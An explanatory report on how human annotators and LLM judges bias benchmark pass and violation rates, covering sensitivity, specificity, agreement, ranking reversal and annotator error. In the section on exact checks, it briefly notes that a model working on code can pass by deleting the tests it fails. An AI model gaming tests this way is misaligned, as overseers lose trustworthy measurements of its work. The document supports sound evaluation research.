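# Human annotators and automated judges as sources of labels for estimating how often AI models pass tasks or violate policies

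## What is being measured, and who can supply the labels?

A benchmark for AI models is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Many benchmarks report the result as a single percentage. In a test of ability, this is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks the model completes correctly. In a safety test, it is the violation rate, the share of responses that break a written policy, for instance by helping with a violent crime. In both cases, a person or a second language model acting as a judge has to read each response and give it a yes-or-no label. The accuracy of the percentage depends on how often those labels are wrong and in which direction.

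### The rate itself

Before anyone labels responses, a benchmark needs to define a population of prompts, the model that answers them, and a property that each response either has or lacks. The benchmark tries to estimate the property's prevalence, which is the share of responses in that population that have it (statisticians call such a target the estimand). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write it as θ = Pr(Z = 1), where Z equals 1 if humans judge a randomly drawn response correct and 0 otherwise. This definition depends on human judgment, which is a problem to the extent that humans disagree. By convention, a "positive" is a response that the benchmark counts, meaning a pass in an ability test or a violation in a safety test.

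The population is the part people most easily leave vague. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

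For violations the choice of population can matter even more, because ordinary users rarely ask for anything forbidden. OpenAI publishes an "extrapolated prevalence" for its models, which is the expected share of all outputs that violate a given category of its policy, leaving aside any safety filters outside the model. OpenAI used conversations that people had held with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, a violation rate of about 1 in 2,100. For GPT-5, OpenAI also built a test set of deliberately difficult conversations and expected worse scores on it. Both results are valid, but they measure prevalence in different populations, so nobody should compare them.

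A rate also measures something different from a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes accuracy evaluation, where the judge grades each response by itself against a rubric or answer key, from preference evaluation, where the judge sees several models' answers together and picks the best. Preference evaluation yields a win rate, which can't substitute for a pass rate. A model can win 70% of its comparisons and still fail most of the tasks if its rivals fail more of them.

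### From a response to a label

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that uses both people and models as labellers. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, began with a written standard that defines 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate, and gives guidance for deciding whether a response violates the standard. The system under test receives a prompt ("How do I make a bomb?" is one of the paper's examples) and answers once, with no follow-up.

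On the human route, the prompt and answer go to three raters at a contracted company. Each rater compares the answer with the standard and marks it violating or nonviolating, and the majority decides. On the automatic route, the prompt and answer go to several language models. MLCommons has fine-tuned some of them for this job, and the others are general-purpose models prompted to give a safety verdict. A rule combines their outputs into one label. MLCommons keeps the rule and the identity of the models secret because a developer who had them could use the ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that still produces some unsafe responses. On both routes, the final result is the percentage of responses labeled violating.

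AILuminate's published scores come from an automated ensemble, and human labels are used to train and check it. Ghosh and colleagues accept that human evaluation of every response would typically give the best labels, but they consider it unscalable and hard to reproduce. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test in version 1.1 has 12,000 private prompts per language, so using three raters per response would require 36,000 ratings for each system in each language.

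The distinction between a rate and a comparison also matters for the benchmark's grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires an absolute violation rate of no more than 0.1%, while the four lower grades depend on the ratio between the system's rate and that of a reference system. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, which produces many false alarms, so the measured rates are probably too high. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has a limited effect on the ratio, since the reference system's rate is inflated in the same way. This only partly protects the ratio, because adding similar numbers of false alarms to two different rates pulls their ratio towards 1. Nothing offsets the inflation when a system's rate is compared with the absolute threshold.

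In tests of ability, a rubric takes the place of the policy. It lists the possible scores and the criteria a response must meet for each, and the same text can go to a person or an automated judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, the simplest judge prompt contained the grading instructions, a description of each score, and slots for the question and the response. The study's nonexpert human graders received the same rubric, plus some instructions discouraging web searches. Rubrics like these often produce a score on a scale, such as 1 to 6 for an essay, and a pass rate then needs a cut-off. The cut-off is part of the definition of a pass, so moving it changes the rate even if every labeller gives the same scores.

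### Kinds of labeller

Many benchmarks need neither human annotators nor automated judges. A program can compare strings when a maths problem has one numerical answer, or run tests on code that a model has written. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching contributed to the scores of 81.3% of them and was the only method in 40.7%. Automated judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

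Exact checks have weaknesses too. String matching can reject a right answer in an unexpected format, and a model working on code can pass by deleting the tests it fails. An exact check is still usually the natural choice where one exists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests judges for items whose answers a program cannot verify. It also warns that a preference for automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score automatically.

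Open-ended responses need labellers. Crowd workers take short jobs through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Trained annotators spend longer with the policy and ideally have someone to ask about it. The improvements Ghosh and colleagues wanted for AILuminate included clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with the annotators. Some labels need a domain expert. In the RAND study, three doctoral-level biologists graded one test set of 48 responses to specialized biology questions, each with its own list of up to 22 criteria. For AILuminate's suicide and self-harm category, a Stanford psychiatry group set out to label unacceptable responses that an average annotator might miss.

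The two main kinds of automatic labeller are prompted language models and trained classifiers. A prompted language model is a general-purpose system given grading instructions, and an evaluator can apply it to a new policy by rewriting the prompt. A trained classifier has learned one labelling task from examples. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, both of which MLCommons considered for its ensemble, are language models fine-tuned to separate safe text from unsafe. Such a classifier can output a probability, which lets its user adjust the threshold for calling something a violation. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

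Automatic labels are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. In the RAND study, administrative assistants worked through 47 essays in about five hours. Dev and colleagues estimated that a judge built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, would need less than a thousandth of the time and money that their nonexpert graders did, and less than 1/400 of the money if the graders earned crowd-platform wages. These are rough calculations from a pilot with six people, but the savings would be large even if the estimates were off by a factor of ten.

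The use of language models as judges spread quickly after 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and studied it systematically. The paper described three versions, in which the judge compares two answers, scores one answer alone, or scores an answer with a reference solution beside it. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This result did a lot to gain acceptance for automated judges, but it concerned only which of two chatbot answers people liked better. A judge that is good at this may still be poor at estimating what share of answers are correct. Fiedler (2026) calls the method a standard tool and notes that evaluators commonly report its raw output without a correction or a confidence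 interval.

### Comparing a judge with a reference

To see how good a judge is, an evaluator needs responses that have both the judge's verdict and a reference label, which everyone agrees to treat as correct. The reference label usually comes from experts, or from several people who have settled their disagreements. Here are invented counts for 1,000 such responses in a safety test.

| | Reference: violation | Reference: no violation | Total |
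| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: violation | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Judge: no violation | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true violation rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The judge-only rate, the share that the judge marks as violations, is 25%.

Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of true violations that the judge catches, here 170 of 200, or 85%. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it clears, here 720 of 800, or 90%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.75. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a J of 0. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are violations, here 170 of 250, or 68%.

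The agreement rate is the share of responses to which the judge and the reference give the same label, which is (170 + 720) / 1,000, or 89%. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with the reference on 80% of responses, but its kappa would be zero, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If this judge flagged the same 25% share of responses at random, it would agree with the reference on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of them. Kappa divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible above it, which gives (0.89 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.69.

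These measures change when violations become rarer. Suppose that only 20 responses in 1,000 are violations and the judge keeps its sensitivity and specificity. It now catches 17 violations and wrongly flags 98 other responses. Agreement rises slightly to 90%, while precision falls to 15% and kappa to about 0.23. So an agreement rate or a precision figure means little without the prevalence of violations in the sample that produced it.

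### Chance error and systematic error

Even with perfect labels, a rate estimated from a sample differs from the true rate, because another sample would have contained different responses. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a proportion p from n independent labels, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 labels and a rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the estimate is 20% plus or minus 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 0.8 points.

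This formula suits an evaluator who treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. As NIST points out, its intervals are too wide for performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, since nobody drew those questions at random. This problem does not yet arise for many benchmarks, since only 16.0% of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

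A judge's mistakes add a different kind of error. In the table, the judge makes 80 false alarms and 30 misses, and the 50 extra false alarms raise the estimated rate from 20% to 25%. Running the judge on more responses from the same population does not reduce this error. After 10,000 verdicts, the usual interval around the judge-only rate would run from roughly 24.2% to 25.8%, which is narrow but well above 20%.

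*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on model win rates whose true values came from human labels. When GPT-5.2 judged answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals around the judge-only rate nearly always contained the true value, because the judge's errors happened to cancel. When GPT-4o mini judged the same model, the intervals never contained it. Ghosh and colleagues thought that evaluator error in AILuminate outweighed both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses.

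*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines the two simplest estimates of a model's failure rate: the average of the human labels alone and the average of the judge's labels alone. Human labels are expensive, so there are few of them and chance error is large, but careful labelling should leave little bias. Judge labels are cheap enough to collect in numbers that make chance error negligible, but they leave a bias of unknown size. In the invented example, that bias is 5 points, which is also the standard error of a rate estimated from 64 correct human labels, so even an unlimited number of that judge's labels would give an estimate only about as accurate as those 64. A better judge's labels would match the accuracy of far more human labels, but an evaluator can't tell from the judge's labels alone which sort of judge they have.

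## How does a judge's error change the reported rate?

The judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the true prevalence determine how far off the judge-only rate is and in which direction. Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### The expected judge-only rate

The responses that a judge marks positive come from two groups. Some are true positives that the judge catches, and their share of all responses is sensitivity × prevalence. The rest are negatives that it flags by mistake, and their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Adding the two gives

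expected judge-only rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

For the invented judge in the earlier table, this is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.25, which matches the 25% calculated from the counts.

Subtracting the prevalence from this expression leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) − sensitivity's shortfall from 1 × prevalence,

or, in words, the share of responses that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. When the true rate is low, there are few positives to miss and many negatives to flag, so false alarms outnumber misses and the judge-only rate is too high. When the true rate is high, misses outnumber false alarms and the judge-only rate is too low. The two cancel at

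crossing point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so its crossing point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The formula gives these expected pass rates:

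| True pass rate | Judge-only pass rate | Bias in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

With this judge, a model that fails everything still scores 30%, and one that passes everything scores only 90%. The reported rate matches the true rate when the model passes 75% of the time. The judge still mislabels about 15% of responses at that point, but half of these errors are passes marked as failures and half are failures marked as passes, so they cancel out in the reported rate.

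The crossing point, where the reported rate equals the true rate, depends on how lenient the judge is. If the judge rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, the crossing point is 25%, and the judge understates any pass rate above that. With equal error rates, it is 50%. A safety judge tuned to miss as few violations as possible, like AILuminate's ensemble, has a high crossing point. Realistic violation rates are usually well below it, so the judge usually overstates them.

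### What happens to the gap between two models

The table also shows that the judge-only rate rises by only 0.6 points for each one-point rise in the true pass rate. This slope is Youden's J, which here is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. Two models with true pass rates of 80% and 90% have expected judge-only rates of 78% and 84%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a linear filter that multiplies every true difference in prevalence by J. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, and J is above zero, the better model still ranks higher given enough responses. But the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. To detect the difference between the 80% and 90% models equally reliably, an evaluator would need about 3.4 times as many judge verdicts as correct labels.

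A judge that is better for comparing models can be worse for reporting a single rate. Collot and colleagues describe two safety judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49), so it preserves more of any true difference between models. But judge B is better for publishing an uncorrected rate, because its judge-only violation rate of 11.6% is much closer to the true rate than judge A's 19.6%.

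Judge A's advantage in comparisons also depends on having many responses. Its extra false alarms add random variation, which at this prevalence almost exactly offsets the benefit of its steeper slope when the number of responses is limited. With very large samples, the random variation becomes negligible and the benefit of the steeper slope remains.

### When violations are rare

False alarms do the most damage when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 1% of responses violate a policy, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Most people would call this a good judge. In 10,000 responses it produces these counts:

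| | Violation | No violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: violation | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Judge: no violation | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge-only rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, a precision of about 31%. Yet the judge agrees with the reference on 97.9% of responses.

A program that always answered "safe" would agree on 99%. Its reported rate of 0% would also be closer to the true rate, off by 1 point rather than the real judge's 1.9. But it would still report 0% for a model that violated the policy constantly, whereas the real judge's rate rises and falls with the true one. Because of this, the real judge's rate can be corrected with a small human-labelled sample.

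Changes in the true violation rate are hard to see when violations are rare. With a specificity of 0.98, a model that never violates the policy still gets a judge-only rate of 2%. If a developer halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the judge-only rate falls from 2.88% to 2.44%, so a 50% reduction looks like a 15% one. This judge overstates every true violation rate below about 17%, the point where its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

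When a benchmark sets an absolute limit on violations, a judge's false positives alone can put a system over it. For example, AILuminate's limit for its top grade is 0.1%, so a judge with a specificity below 99.9% would, on average, put even a flawless system over that limit. Improving the judge's sensitivity wouldn't help, because a flawless system has no violations to detect.

### What a high agreement rate allows

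Developers of judges often report an agreement rate with humans as evidence that the judge is good enough. Agreement limits the bias only loosely, because the disagreement rate is false alarms plus misses, while the bias is false alarms minus misses. If a judge disagrees with the reference on 10% of responses, the bias could be anywhere from zero, if the two kinds of error cancel, to 10 points in either direction, if all the errors are of one kind.

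*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge that agrees with the true labels at rate r can bias the reported rate by as much as 1 − r, upwards or downwards. The full upward bias is possible whenever there are enough negatives for every error to be a false alarm, and the full downward bias whenever there are enough positives for every error to be a miss.

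When violations are rare, the bias is usually close to this worst case. The judge in the example above makes 208 errors in 10,000 responses, and 198 of them are false alarms because almost all of the responses are harmless. Its agreement rate limits the bias to at most 2.08 points, and the actual bias is 1.88 points.

Ranking models correctly requires even more agreement. If a judge agrees with the reference on 90% of the responses from each of two models, it could overstate the weaker model's rate by 10 points and understate the stronger model's by 10, which would reverse any true gap smaller than 20 points. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only for models whose true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Judges on MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot benchmark, agreed with experts about 85% of the time, which by this rule could guarantee the right order only for models more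 than 30 points apart. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so a guarantee would require agreement above 99% for every model compared.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and rankings can stay accurate at much lower agreement. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and picked a random wrong answer to the rest. The order of the models barely changed, because the judge's errors did not depend on which model it was grading and so shrank all the gaps between models by about the same factor. The accuracy of a ranking depends on whether the judge's error rates change from one model to the next, which a single agreement figure does not measure.

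### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A result from Dorner and colleagues gives a simple reason to expect a judge's error rates to change with the model. They consider questions with two possible answers and a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key. They assume that every model under test gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. They prove that the judge then ranks these models in the reverse of their true order.

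A judge that grades against its own answers can give a more accurate model a lower score, because it marks right answers wrong wherever its own answer is wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. A model that is right on those questions and another 5% gets credit for the 80% but not for the 5%. On the remaining 15%, the model and the judge give the same wrong answer, so the judge marks it correct and the model scores 95%. A model that is right on 95% of the questions, including the judge's 80%, shares the judge's wrong answer on only 5%, so it scores 85%. A perfect model scores 80%, since it gets credit only where the judge is also right.

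The judge agrees with the true labels on 80% of responses from each of these models, so its agreement rate looks stable. But its specificity is zero, because it accepts every wrong answer from them. Youden's J is therefore negative, and the judge reverses the gap between two models instead of shrinking it. Measuring J on responses from weaker models, whose mistakes the judge can spot, would not reveal this.

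Dorner and colleagues illustrate the result on MMLU, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly. The stronger models were Claude Sonnet and fictitious versions of it, which they made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 or 10 points. In a second test with only real models, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The order changed a great deal but was not fully reversed.

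MMLU questions have four options, so two models can both be wrong without agreeing, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 of these questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. If the 80% judge above gave the same wrong answer as each model on 60% of the questions that model got wrong, the 85% model would score 89% and the 95% model would score 83%, so the less accurate model would still score higher.

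Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company to judge all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They also found that more accurate models, even those from different companies, tend to share more of their errors, so choosing a judge from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

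Both papers use the judge's own answers as the answer key, so grading a question is exactly as hard as answering it. Many real judges have a rubric or a reference solution, which may let them detect mistakes they would have made themselves. The full reversal is therefore most plausible when new models are tested on hard questions and the judge has neither.

Judges tend to do better in ordinary comparisons of models that span a wide range of ability. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared judges' scores for nine models with human scores. Even the judges that agreed best with humans gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones, but most judges' rankings had a correlation above 0.7 with the human ranking. That is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but several models could still swap places.

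A judge's errors can reverse which of two models appears better when their true scores are close. When Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, the better one was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but two judges each scored it more than 11 points behind.

### Confidence intervals that miss the true rate

A confidence interval around the judge-only rate allows for chance error but not for bias, so it is an interval for the share of responses the judge would mark positive.

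Lee and colleagues ran a simulation to test how often such an interval contains the true pass rate. They used the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and set the true pass rate to each of 21 values from 0% to 100%. At each value they generated 10,000 datasets, each with 1,000 test items labeled only by the judge and 200 trusted items that also had true labels. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of datasets. At all but a few of the 21 values, the uncorrected interval almost never contained it. A corrected interval, which used the 200 trusted items to estimate the judge's error rates, contained it in close to 95% of datasets at every value.

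The bias formula shows when the confidence interval is still likely to contain the true rate. At a true rate of 75% there is no bias, so coverage is the full 95%. Near that rate, the interval from 1,000 verdicts extends less than 3 points to each side, so even a small bias reduces coverage substantially. At a true rate of 70% the bias is 2 points, and the usual approximation puts coverage at about 70%. At 65% the bias is 4 points and coverage is about 20%. By 50% the bias is 10 points, and the interval has essentially no chance of containing the true rate.

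More verdicts make coverage worse. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, coverage at a true rate of 70% falls from about 70% to under 1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found the same pattern in simulations with other error rates. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, uncorrected confidence intervals came near their intended coverage only at a true rate of 50%, where such a judge's reported rate matches the true rate on average.

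In one of the paper's real datasets, the bias changes the apparent winner. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, preferred Claude Opus 4 to Qwen3-235B in 45.1% of 494 comparisons. A win rate follows the same formula as a pass rate, with a vote for Claude as the positive class. As a judge, GPT-4o mini had an estimated sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.44 on these comparisons, which gives an expected judge-only win rate of about 62%. The estimates for the newer GPT-5.2 were 0.64 and 0.50, which give about 56%. Both win rates are rough because the error rates came from only about 50 labelled comparisons, but both are above 50%, unlike the human voters' rate. The uncorrected intervals had 0% coverage with either judge.

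## How far can human labels be trusted as the standard?

The calculations so far have treated the reference label as correct. But the label comes from people, who often disagree about the same response. Annotators sometimes make mistakes because they are tired or rushed. The rubric may allow two readings, or an annotator may not know enough about the subject. Careful, well-informed people also sometimes have different views about what is harmful or good. These causes need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not fix another.

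### What one annotator's errors do

Suppose that 5% of responses violate a policy, and that a single annotator labels them with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. In 10,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator: violation | 450 | 285 | 735 |
| Annotator: no violation | 50 | 9,215 | 9,265 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

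The human violation rate is about 7.4%, when the true rate is 5%. A judge with these error rates would have the same bias.

Now suppose an evaluator uses these labels to check a perfect judge, which flags the 500 true violations and nothing else. The judge clears 285 of the 735 responses that the annotator called violations, so it seems to miss 39% of violations. Its measured specificity is still 99.5%, because the annotator overlooked only 50 violations. An evaluator who believed these figures might make the judge stricter, which would make it worse. Using them to correct the judge's violation rate would change it from the true 5% to 7.4%.

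### Slips and careless work

Extra annotators help a lot with slips, provided their errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on a response doesn't make another's more likely. If three such annotators vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same response:

majority sensitivity = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

majority false-alarm rate = 0.03³ + 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 ≈ 0.0026

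The human rate is then 0.05 × 0.972 + 0.95 × 0.0026, or about 5.1%, and a perfect judge scored against the human labels seems to miss only about 5% of violations.

The benefit of taking a majority vote among three annotators depends on all three doing the work. If one of them clicks at random, the majority label is wrong exactly as often as a single careful annotator's, because the two careful annotators decide the label when they agree and the random click decides it when they don't. So removing careless annotators can help more than adding new ones.

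Careless work is common enough to plan for. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people with language models at telling whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. The researchers had paid all 41, so each usable label cost more than twice the nominal price. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the safety of chatbot conversations and dropped 19 for poor work. Some had worked suspiciously fast, and some had given every conversation the same label.

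Test questions with known answers are another safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who label with a model's help, used four, taken from items on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. Such questions catch people who aren't reading, but they are much less likely to catch someone who misapplies the rubric to hard cases, because the researchers picked items that were easy to agree on. Training also has a limited effect on slips, since a tired annotator may know the rule and still make a mistake.

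### Misreadings that annotators share

An unclear rubric can lead everyone to the same wrong label. Suppose a policy bans instructions for violence, and its writers meant to exempt obvious fiction but forgot to say so. Every annotator flags the fiction. In the example above, let this account for 2 points of the 3% false-alarm rate, and let the remaining errors be independent as before. Each annotator is exactly as accurate as in the original example, but the vote works very differently:

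| | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate from one annotator | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Rate from a majority of three | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Violations a perfect judge seems to miss, against the majority | 5% | 28% |

Three annotators are barely better than one, and a hundred would still report about 6.9%. Yet agreement between annotators goes up, because they now make many of the same mistakes. Anyone who picked the set of labels with the higher kappa would therefore pick the worse of the two.

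The misreading also distorts comparisons between judges. A judge that catches every violation but also flags the fiction would seem to miss under 1% of violations, while the perfect judge would seem to miss 28%. A judge could realistically flag the fiction when its prompt contains the same unclear rubric that the annotators read.

The remedy is to rewrite the rubric, but someone first has to notice the problem. Adjudication, in which annotators or a senior colleague settle disagreements, is a common way to find out where a rubric is unclear. In a typical case, from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers independently coded the same open-ended survey answers and reached a reliability of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. They then resolved their disagreements and reported 100% final agreement. The 0.65 is more informative, because people can reach full agreement after a discussion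 either because the label is right or because one person gave way.

Adjudication can also miss errors that all the annotators share, since people normally adjudicate only the responses on which annotators disagree. In the example, all the annotators wrongly flag the same 190 harmless responses in every 10,000, so none of these would be adjudicated. To find them, the people who wrote the policy would have to read a random sample of the undisputed labels.

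### Annotators who lack expertise

If most annotators can't recognize a dangerous chemical procedure or a bad legal argument, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it than a single annotator. Clearer instructions help somewhat, but they can't replace the missing knowledge.

The DICES data allow a direct comparison of crowd and expert safety labels. In each of the 350 conversations, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each crowd rater read every conversation and answered questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and other policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater said yes to any question. An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five other experts verified the label.

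The crowd majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts called the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did, so the violation rate was 26 points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where far fewer conversations are borderline, but it is large enough to obscure most differences between models.

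The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they are the better authority on whether a reply breaks the company's policy, and by that standard the crowd seems to have missed violations. But if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the public finds the replies unsafe, the crowd's answer is closer to the target. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and poor items.

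Other evidence also tends to favour more qualified annotators, though less dramatically. In a small pilot in the pronoun study, local students were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowd workers the coding tasks from 14 papers. Each task had 20 texts, half of them the ones language models had agreed on most and half the ones they had agreed on least. The crowd workers disagreed more with one another on the texts the models had agreed on least, so part of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the texts. But they also agreed less with the human coders than the coders agreed with one another, on both the more and the less reliable tasks.

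Experts do not always agree with each other either. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) recruited 47 people with professional experience in European business to write 413 questions and grade the answers of six language models. The questions described realistic decisions in some detail, and each answer ran to about 7,500 words. Two experts from the relevant field graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. Each expert scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements specific to the question, and ranked all six answers. Each question took around five hours.

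The two experts agreed only modestly. Their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, they put about two-thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order, when chance would give half. Experts were much more consistent with themselves, as the order implied by an expert's scores matched that expert's own ranking with a τ of 0.77. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between the experts.

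The experts agreed more on the checklist than on the scores. The correlation between two experts was 0.52 for the share of checklist requirements met and only 0.29 for the average score on the five qualities. Experts can more easily agree on whether an answer mentions consulting the works council than on whether its reasoning deserves a 3 or a 4. This is a good reason to split rubrics into small, specific items where the task allows it, although an answer can then earn credit only for things the checklist's author thought of in advance.

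These correlations also roughly indicate how many experts a benchmark would need. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average over k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two of them. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, a benchmark would need about ten experts per answer for the scores and about four for the checklist. The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so these numbers would be too optimistic if experts misread answers in the same way.

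Much of this noise averages out over 413 questions when the aim is to rank models. Every gap between neighbouring models in Arnal and colleagues' ranking was far too large to be due to chance. Noise affects a pass rate more, because errors around a pass mark don't fully cancel. If most of a model's answers fall a little short of the mark, random variation in the grading moves more answers from fail to pass than from pass to fail, and the pass rate comes out too high. It comes out too low for a model whose answers mostly pass.

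### Responses on which careful people differ

Even attentive, expert annotators with the clearest possible rubric will disagree on some labels. One person may find a joke about a religion harmless and another may find it hateful, without either making a mistake.

A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. If 40% of people consider a response unsafe, a panel of three drawn at random will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. A large enough panel would reliably call it safe, but only by discarding the opinion of the 40% who disagree. Further training could also produce agreement, by teaching annotators to give the answer that the trainer prefers. That training is reasonable if the benchmark measures compliance with a company's policy, but it makes the labels misleading if the benchmark is meant to measure what people find harmful.

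Researchers can instead keep the distribution of labels. The DICES dataset has 104 usable ratings for each of its 350 conversations, where most projects collect three to five. Just over 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". With so many ratings, a researcher can report what share of people object to each response, compare groups of raters, or repeatedly draw small panels to see how much the result changes. Aroyo and colleagues balanced their recruitment by age and ethnicity to support such analyses, and found that some demographic characteristics matter more than others. However, the distribution alone doesn't show why raters disagree. A 70–30 split may reflect a difference of opinion or a rubric that 30% of raters misread.

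Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a single rater thinks more than one label is defensible. They attribute this to ambiguity, when the rater lacks some context, and vagueness, when the instructions don't fully define the property being rated. Most rating tasks still require one label, so a person and an automated judge may choose different labels even when they see the response the same way.

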